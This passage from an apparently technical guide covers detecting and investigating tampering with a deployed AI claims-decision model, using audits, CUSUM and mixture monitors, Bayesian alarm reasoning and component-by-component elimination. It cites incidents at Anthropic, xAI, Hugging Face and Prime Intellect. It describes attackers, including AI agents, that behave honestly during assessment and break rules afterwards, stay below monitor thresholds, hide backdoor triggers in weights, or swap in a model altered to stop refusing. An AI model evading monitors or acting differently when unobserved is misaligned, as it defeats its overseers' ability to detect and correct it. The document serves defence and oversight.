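The poker cheats were also unusually greedy. One of the players who investigated Absolute Poker told reporters that nobody would have suspected anything if the cheater there had deliberately lost a few hands. The insurer's attacker, who alters one claim in a thousand, is much more like a cheater who takes that precaution.

In a retrospective test of outcome monitoring, researchers charted deaths from 1993 to 1999 among the patients of each of 1,009 British family doctors. One of the doctors, Harold Shipman, was murdering patients during those years. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital, 12 doctors' charts crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman's. Eleven of the 12 worked in areas with more care homes than average. Such monitoring could have directed attention to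 Shipman, but also to 11 other doctors.

### Random audits and suspicious cases

Auditors find more wrong decisions when they audit suspicious claims than when they audit random ones. But the share of suspicious claims they overturn is a poor estimate of the share of all claims decided wrongly, and an attacker who learns what looks suspicious can avoid it. An attacker can't evade random audits this way, because they don't depend on how a claim looks.

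Cao tested two methods of deciding when to audit more cases, using models that made predictions from US census data. One method increased auditing when the incoming cases started to look different, and the other used only the results of earlier audits. When a harmful change also altered the incoming cases, the first method detected it after 838 to 2,230 cases. The fastest of three designs that used only earlier audit results took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long.

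The results reversed when Cao changed the outcomes but not the incoming cases. With the smallest audit budget, on a model that predicted travel times, the first method failed to detect the change within 200,000 cases in all 500 runs. A method based on earlier audit results failed in only two runs, and a combination of the two failed in 49.

Tampering with the insurer's model is more like the second experiment, because the incoming claims can look much the same before and after. The insurer therefore shouldn't rely on changes in those claims to decide when to audit. If it uses 410 of its 500 daily reviews for mismatches between models and the other 90 for randomly chosen claims, the random reviews alone take about 16 days to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, instead of three.

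It can recover some of that loss by giving every claim a known chance of an audit and weighting the results. If claim *i* has probability π*ᵢ* of being audited, an estimate of the overall error rate is

(1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*/π*ᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the audited claims, *yᵢ* is 1 if the auditors overturn the decision and 0 if they uphold it, and *N* is the number of claims decided. This works only if no claim has a zero chance. As with reruns on the reference model, the insurer should draw the sample itself after it has received the decisions.

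### Results that arrive late or never

A human audit takes days and provides only a second opinion on the same documents. The actual outcome may not be known until much later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time from a decision until its result is known the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for medical predictions.

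If the insurer learns after 90 days whether a repair was genuine, the attacker collects on 900 claims before the first result arrives, whatever statistical rule the insurer uses. Organisations often monitor the incoming data during this blind period, when outcomes are not yet known. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. Monitoring detected every artificial change that altered the transactions' features. It missed changes that altered only which transactions were fraudulent, because the features looked the same.

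A model's decision can prevent or change the outcome needed to check it. A lender that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that in medicine, the model's recommendation can change the treatment and so the result. A lender could accept some losses and approve a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects to see how many repay, but a hospital can't ethically withhold treatment for the same purpose.

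Hospitals can sometimes use a substitute for the true result. The same review describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. The language model can also be wrong or compromised, so the hospital has to check it too.

### Ordinary drift

Decision rates change for many reasons other than tampering. In Cao's census data, the populations of Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by about the same amount. A model trained on Californians had an error rate of 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. An alarm based on population differences would have treated DC and South Dakota alike. Such an alarm also wastes audits, since the method that responded to unusual incoming cases selected over 99% of the harmless DC cases for audit.

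Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose testing whether a change has made the current decision worse than the best available one. Their example is a city divided into two police districts. If demand grows evenly, the boundary is still in the right place, even though any statistical test would notice the growth. If demand moves to one corner, the city should redraw the boundary. The test measures

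Δ = (expected cost of the current decision) − (expected cost of the best decision under present conditions)

and raises an alarm only when Δ exceeds a tolerance.

For the insurer, this is a reason to monitor how often auditors overturn decisions rather than how often the model approves claims. A hailstorm may double the number of claims and raise the approval rate, but if auditors still overturn 2% of decisions, the model is doing as well as before. Comparing garages in the same region also helps, since they all had the same hail. Slow drift is harder to handle, because an insurer that keeps updating its baseline to follow the drift may also include the effects of a slow attack in that baseline.

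### Attackers who stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows the threshold can alter fewer claims or spread them over more groups. Nagaraj proposes using CUSUM charts to decide when a self-updating model needs closer review, but also proves that if a monitor can't distinguish behaviours that differ by less than some small amount, there is always a range of weight changes it can't detect. The proof doesn't establish how large that range is. Nagaraj concludes that an organisation also needs periodic audits with direct access to the model.

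Even when an attack is spread across many accounts, the money eventually has to reach someone, and those payments can link the accounts. The poker cheats at UltimateBet used 117 usernames, but the regulator found that the vast majority of the cheating accounts had moved money through one person's player accounts. The insurer should therefore group claims by owner, bank account and address as well as by the garage's name. Ten garages with one altered claim a day each look almost normal, but if they all pay the same person, a chart for that person combines their claims.

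An attacker who stays below the threshold also makes less money. If the attacker altered one claim a day instead of 10, outcome monitoring would almost certainly miss it, but the insurer would lose a tenth as much. Missing a small number of altered decisions is more serious in a hospital than in repair claims, because a single wrong diagnosis can kill someone.

### Faults that start after approval

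It would be simpler to test the model so thoroughly before approval that nobody had to monitor it afterwards. Singh proves that this can't work against an attacker who waits. The attacker behaves exactly like an honest system during the assessment, sees that the organisation has approved the model, and starts the attack afterwards. If nobody inspects the system after that or can withdraw the approval, the expected number of extra failures is at least

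*H*·(*v* − *p*)·(1 − γ),

where *H* is the number of decisions that the approval covers, *v* is the failure rate during the attack, *p* is the normal rate and γ is the chance that the assessment rejects an honest system.

Suppose the insurer approves a model for a year, or 3.65 million claims, and its assessment passes an honest model 95% of the time. The attacker's 10 claims a day raise the error rate by 0.098 percentage points, so the formula gives about 3,400 extra wrong decisions. The formula doesn't include the assessment's length or difficulty, so a harder assessment can lower this number only by rejecting more honest models.

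In an experiment by Singh, an AI agent passed an assessment on simulated banking tasks in all 48 runs. Singh then continued each run twice, once with an attack and once without. The agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of 191 without it. The attacker may not need to be told when the assessment ends. A language model acting as the attacker saw only unreliable hints, but its average estimate of the chance that the assessment was over rose from 7% during the assessment to 74% afterwards.

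The other half of Singh's result is more encouraging. If the organisation keeps running the mixture monitor and permanently withdraws the model when it raises an alarm, then for *H* of at least 8 the number of failures above the reference rate can't exceed

√{½·*H*·[ln(*H*/α) + ε]} + 1, where ε = (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀).

This holds for every attacker, including one who can see the monitor's current value. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of *H*, while damage without monitoring grows in proportion to *H*. In one simulated setting, the best possible attacker caused about 13.7 extra failures in 100 cases and 19.8 in 200. A monitor set for a single raised failure rate allowed 35.2 in 100 cases, because the attacker could stay just below the monitor's break-even point.

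Live tests on AI agents gave similar results. In 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, the mixture monitor cut violations from an average of 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew its rule and could see its value. It stopped 45 of the 48 deployments and raised no false alarms in 48 deployments without an attack. Stopping early explains only part of the reduction. The agents completed an average of 12.21 tasks instead of 24, which would have produced about 6.1 violations at the original rate of one every two tasks.

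The guarantee is too loose to protect the insurer against 10 altered claims a day. With a year of audits (182,500 claims), a normal rate of 2% and α = 0.05, the bound is about 1,580 extra wrong decisions among the audited claims. That corresponds to over 31,000 among all claims, while the attacker needs only 3,650. The result also assumes that the outcomes are trustworthy and that the failures before an alarm are tolerable.

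The insurer also needs someone with the authority to withdraw the model, and another way to decide 10,000 claims a day. A model from another developer, hosted elsewhere, is a safer replacement than an earlier approved version, which might contain the same backdoor. An insurer that uses such a model for cross-checking already has it running.

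## Investigating an alarm

If the chart for one small chain of garages crosses its threshold, someone may have tampered with the model, but a software fault, higher parts prices or chance could also have set off the alarm. The insurer has to act before it knows the cause. It should first preserve the records, then limit the harm, then find the cause by elimination, and only then correct past decisions.

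### Preserving the evidence

Evidence can disappear within hours. An attacker who hears about the investigation can restore the approved files, and a nightly restart erases anything that existed only in a server's memory. Before anyone repairs or restarts a server, the insurer should copy the decision records, the model files and prompts, the attestation reports, and the logs of who deployed what. It should also suspend the scheduled deletion of claim documents, because nobody can replay a claim without them. The people who make the copies should not be able to change the model, the prompt or the logs, because the attacker may be someone with that access.

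Investigators also need permission to read the cases. When users complained about Claude models in August 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Claims contain medical and financial details, so the insurer should decide in advance who may open them during an investigation.

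The logs may be too long for people to read unaided. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The company advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

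### The probability of a compromise after one alarm and after two

How far the insurer should go depends on how likely a compromise is. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (power / false-alarm rate),

where the odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone is altering decisions in any given month. This figure and most of the others here are guesses. Together, the garage charts raise an alarm in 80% of months with an attack and 5% of months without one. The routine reruns of 1% of claims on the reference model detect the attack in about 95% of months with one, and produce a large, unexplained mismatch in 1% of months without one. The table applies these rates to 100,000 imaginary months.

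| Months in which | With an attack | Without an attack | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything happens | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| A garage chart raises an alarm | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| The reruns also find a large mismatch | 76 | 50 | 60% |

After one alarm, the odds are still about 62 to 1 against an attack. A second alarm of a different kind makes an attack more likely than not. If the starting probability were instead 1 in 10,000, the probability of an attack would be 0.16% after the first alarm and 13% after the second. If it were 1 in 100, these figures would be 14% and 94%.

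The calculation multiplies the evidence from the two checks, which is valid only if their false alarms have separate causes. A new electric car with expensive parts, for example, could raise the overturn rate at certain garages and also make other models disagree about their bills. If the second alarm accompanied 25% of the chart's false alarms, instead of 1%, the final probability of a compromise would be about 6%. Reruns are a good second check because unusual claims affect the approved model and its reference copy in the same way.

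If the reruns find nothing that month, the probability falls to 0.08%, slightly below where it began. Reruns can't detect a backdoor in the approved weights, so finding nothing isn't evidence against one.

### Limiting the harm

At 1.6%, the insurer has no good reason to shut the model down. If each claim takes ten minutes, deciding all 10,000 by hand would take more than 200 people a total of about 1,700 hours a day. The insurer can instead hold payments to the suspect chain and have a person check all 50 of the chain's daily claims, which takes a little over eight hours. At 60%, it should replace the model for every claim.

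If the problem began just after an update, the insurer should normally go back to an earlier signed version. If the fault could be in the weights, the insurer should switch to its cross-checking model instead. In either case, it should keep a copy of the suspect system on an isolated machine for the investigators.

Investigators can also use a rollback to an earlier version as a test. If auditors check every claim from the affected chain, they can tell within a day or two whether errors have dropped. A drop doesn't identify the cause, though, because a rollback usually changes several things at once, and the attacker may have noticed it and stopped.

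### Finding the cause by elimination

The investigation has four steps:

1. Compare the hashes in the affected records and of the preserved files with the approved list, and check the attestation reports.
2. Replay the affected claims on the reference model with the recorded prompt, settings and seed. Then replay them with the approved prompt and settings.
3. Give the same claims to models from other developers.
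4. Change one component at a time until the fault appears or disappears.

A dishonest host can record a false hash, so investigators should continue even if the hashes match. The replay must use the prompt text from the preserved files. Investigators should also replay some unaffected claims to learn how often rounding alone changes a decision.

| Result | What it points to | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
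| A hash or attestation report doesn't match | Substitution, a changed setup or an update that nobody recorded | Compare the files and find out who deployed them |
| The replay with recorded settings differs from the record | Substitution, settings altered without a record, or a serving fault | See whether the differences follow particular servers, times or garages |
| The replay matches with the recorded prompt or settings but not with the approved ones | A changed prompt or changed settings | Undo the changes one at a time |
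| Both replays match the record, but other models disagree | A fault or compromise in the approved weights, or a hard case | Vary the garage's name and the invoice text, and have experts decide the claims |
| All the models agree, but outcomes are still odd | A change in the claims, false documents or a fault that the models share | Inspect cars and receipts, and compare similar garages |

A serving fault is an error in the software or hardware that runs a model whose weights are correct. In a replay, it can look just like substitution, but the two usually affect different claims. The suspect chain sends 50 of the day's 10,000 claims, so only about one in 200 errors from a random fault should fall on its claims. If three of five mismatches came from that chain, the probability of a random fault producing that result would be about one in 800,000. This calculation holds only if the insurer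 drew the replayed claims at random from the whole workload. If it replayed mostly the chain's claims, most of the mismatches would come from the chain whatever the cause.

When both replays match and other models disagree, investigators can search for a trigger more easily than the testers could before approval, because they now have claims that probably contain it. They can change only the garage's name on an invoice, and if the model then rejects the bill, the name affected the decision. They can also replace half of the invoice's text with text from an honest invoice and see whether the model still approves it. If one short phrase is responsible, repeating this on the half that contains it narrows 400 words down to one or two in about nine rounds. Even a clear result doesn't prove intent, since a model trained on past claims might have learned to approve bills from a garage whose bills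 were always honest.

If every model agrees, they may all have received the same false invoice. An engineer can check this faster by inspecting the car than by running more tests on the models.

### Changing one component at a time

A decision system has at least six components to test: the weights, chat template, system prompt, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. Investigators should start with the approved setup and swap in one suspect component at a time, then start with the suspect setup and restore one approved component at a time. For six components, this takes 12 tests, while testing every combination would take 64.

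Because components can interact, investigators need to test both by adding each change to the approved setup and by undoing each change in the suspect setup. If two changes cause harm only together, adding either one to the approved setup causes no fault, but undoing either one in the suspect setup removes the fault. If each change causes harm alone, undoing one leaves the fault in place, but adding either one to the approved setup reproduces it.

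Investigators can also apply this test to individual lines of a prompt. In its 2026 investigation of the Claude Code decline, Anthropic found the harmful line about short answers by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each. xAI seems to have used the same method in July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a post from Grok's account that attributes the behaviour to three lines identified through "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation removes one part to see what changes). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* also reports that xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the prompt, not the underlying model.

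The test setup has to match the live one exactly. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 later found it when Anthropic provided the faulty changes and the other code needed for context, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Having a current model review every recent change is therefore an easy early step.

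### Three serving faults at Anthropic

The complaints of August 2025 had three overlapping causes, none of them malicious. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased this share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. On 25 August, a configuration error on one type of chip began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. Around the same time, new sampling code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token.

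Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Sampling can also easily miss a small, intermittent fault. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, investigators need to send about 370 requests to the live system for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They should send these in separate sessions. Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so some users had repeated trouble and others had none.

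That "sticky" routing also weakens the rule that random faults don't benefit any particular party. If the insurer's software sent all of one garage's claims in a single session, an ordinary fault could affect that garage alone and look like tampering. Repeating the claims in new sessions would distinguish such a fault from tampering.

The compiler bug was harder to investigate because its effects changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. A replay on the insurer's reference model would have shown that something was wrong with the recorded answer, but failing to reproduce the fault on the host's server would not have cleared the host.

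Comparing platforms can narrow the search. Amazon and Google also serve Claude, and neither the stray characters nor the compiler bug affected their customers. If an insurer can send the same claims to the same model on two platforms and the problem appears on only one, the insurer can rule out the weights as the cause.

### An unauthorised prompt at xAI

An unauthorised prompt change caused Grok's fixation on South African politics in May 2025. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI dated the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and acknowledged that it bypassed its review of prompt changes. xAI didn't name anyone or explain how the change got through.

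Grok's answers suggested that the prompt was the cause. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said that a chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever the question, Newsday reported. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response. A prompt that affects only certain garages would leave a similar but weaker clue, such as the same unusual justification on many of their claims.

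Grok also told a user that a "rogue employee" was responsible. Investigators should check the deployment log to find out who edited the prompt. They shouldn't treat a model's answer as evidence, because the model has no record of who made the edit and can repeat what people are saying online.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock. It had already blamed an employee for an unapproved change to the prompt that February, and the outdated instruction caused trouble again in July. Finding the responsible line didn't fix the process that let it through.

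### A substituted model at Prime Intellect

Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, reports that an intruder replaced the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model that the infrastructure company Prime Intellect was serving to customers. The replacement, which ran from 8 to 10 November 2026, was a public copy that someone had modified so that it would not refuse harmful requests.

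The intruder left the chat template, tokenizer and serving configuration alone, so hashes of those files would have matched. The modified model also did as well as the original on two capability benchmarks, so an investigator who checked only general ability would have cleared it. But on safety tests it refused almost nothing. A hash of the weights would have exposed the swap, and so would replaying requests that the original model refuses. Capability benchmarks can miss a change like this, so the insurer should replay the claims that raised the alarm before it runs any standard test.

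### Which past decisions to reopen

The cause determines how far back the insurer has to go.

| Cause | Decisions to recheck | How to recheck them |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt or settings | Every record with the wrong hash or settings | Rerun them with the approved setup |
| Substitution or a serving fault | Everything from the start of the fault to the repair | Rerun them on the reference model |
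| Compromise in the approved weights | Everything that version decided, starting with the suspect garages | Use another developer's model, then people |
| False documents or a shared fault | Claims that paid the same people | Have people inspect the evidence |

The attack often starts before the first alarm. It may also have started before a day when random reruns found nothing, since those reruns miss the attack on most days. A better method is to pick a past day and rerun all 50 of the suspect chain's claims from that day. About 10 will differ if the attack was under way. If the attack ran without a break, the insurer can halve the remaining period each time and search a year for the first day in about nine rounds, or 450 reruns.

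Exact incident times help customers check their own decisions. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice from Anthropic that one period of poor answers lasted from 17:30 UTC on 25 August 2025 to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. The insurer would process about 23,500 claims in those 56.5 hours. If a host had swapped the model for that long and rigged 10 claims a day, rerunning every claim would flag about 24 rigged decisions and perhaps another 24 that changed because of rounding. People could review all of them in a day.

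A backdoor in the approved weights takes far more work to clean up. Over a year, another developer's model would disagree with about 146,000 ordinary decisions, and reviewing them would take over 24,000 hours. If the investigators have found the trigger, they can search the stored invoices for it. Otherwise they can begin with the suspect chain, where the models would disagree on about 4,200 claims over the year, which would take 700 hours to review.

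Reviewers should decide reopened claims without seeing the original answer. Wrongful rejections should come first, because those claimants may be out of pocket and have no way to know that the model was at fault. The insurer shouldn't demand money back from a garage based on a rerun alone, since the garage may be honest and the first decision may have been right.

### Whom to tell

If the insurer suspects the hosting company's staff, it should copy the evidence before contacting anyone there, and then contact someone who doesn't run the service. It should tell the model's supplier about a suspected backdoor quickly, because the supplier's other customers are running the same weights. Hugging Face reported its break-in to the police, brought in outside forensic specialists, and promised to contact affected partners and customers directly. An insurer's legal duties to notify regulators and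 claimants vary by country, so its lawyers should establish what they are before an incident.

Early notices can be useful even when they are incomplete. Anthropic posted updates on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), while it was still investigating. An update on 12 September added another model to the list of those affected, and the full explanation followed on 17 September. Prime Intellect disclosed its substitution nine days after it ended, and for those nine days customers had no reason to recheck the answers they had received.

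### Returning the model to service

Investigators have the best evidence for a repair when they can put the fault into a sound copy of the system, see the same wrong decisions, and stop them by removing the fault. The insurer also has to close the route the attacker used. If it restores the approved prompt but leaves the contractor's password active, the attacker could put the sentence about certain garages back the next day. After its break-in, Hugging Face fixed the original weakness, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

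The insurer should then add a test that would have caught the fault. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. The insurer should also repeat the failed cases whenever it removes a temporary fix, because the fix may have been hiding a bug that is still there. At Anthropic, a workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the compiler bug, and engineers exposed it when they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

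Sometimes nobody finds the cause. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there as a precaution. That was sensible for an accidental bug, but an attacker can pause until the investigation ends, so a few weeks without problems are weak evidence that an unexplained case of suspected tampering is over. The insurer could reinstall the signed files on rebuilt machines with new credentials, audit every claim from the suspect chain for several months, and continue random audits elsewhere.

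If the evidence suggests that the approved weights themselves are compromised, the model shouldn't return to service, because blocking the one trigger that investigators found would leave any others in place.
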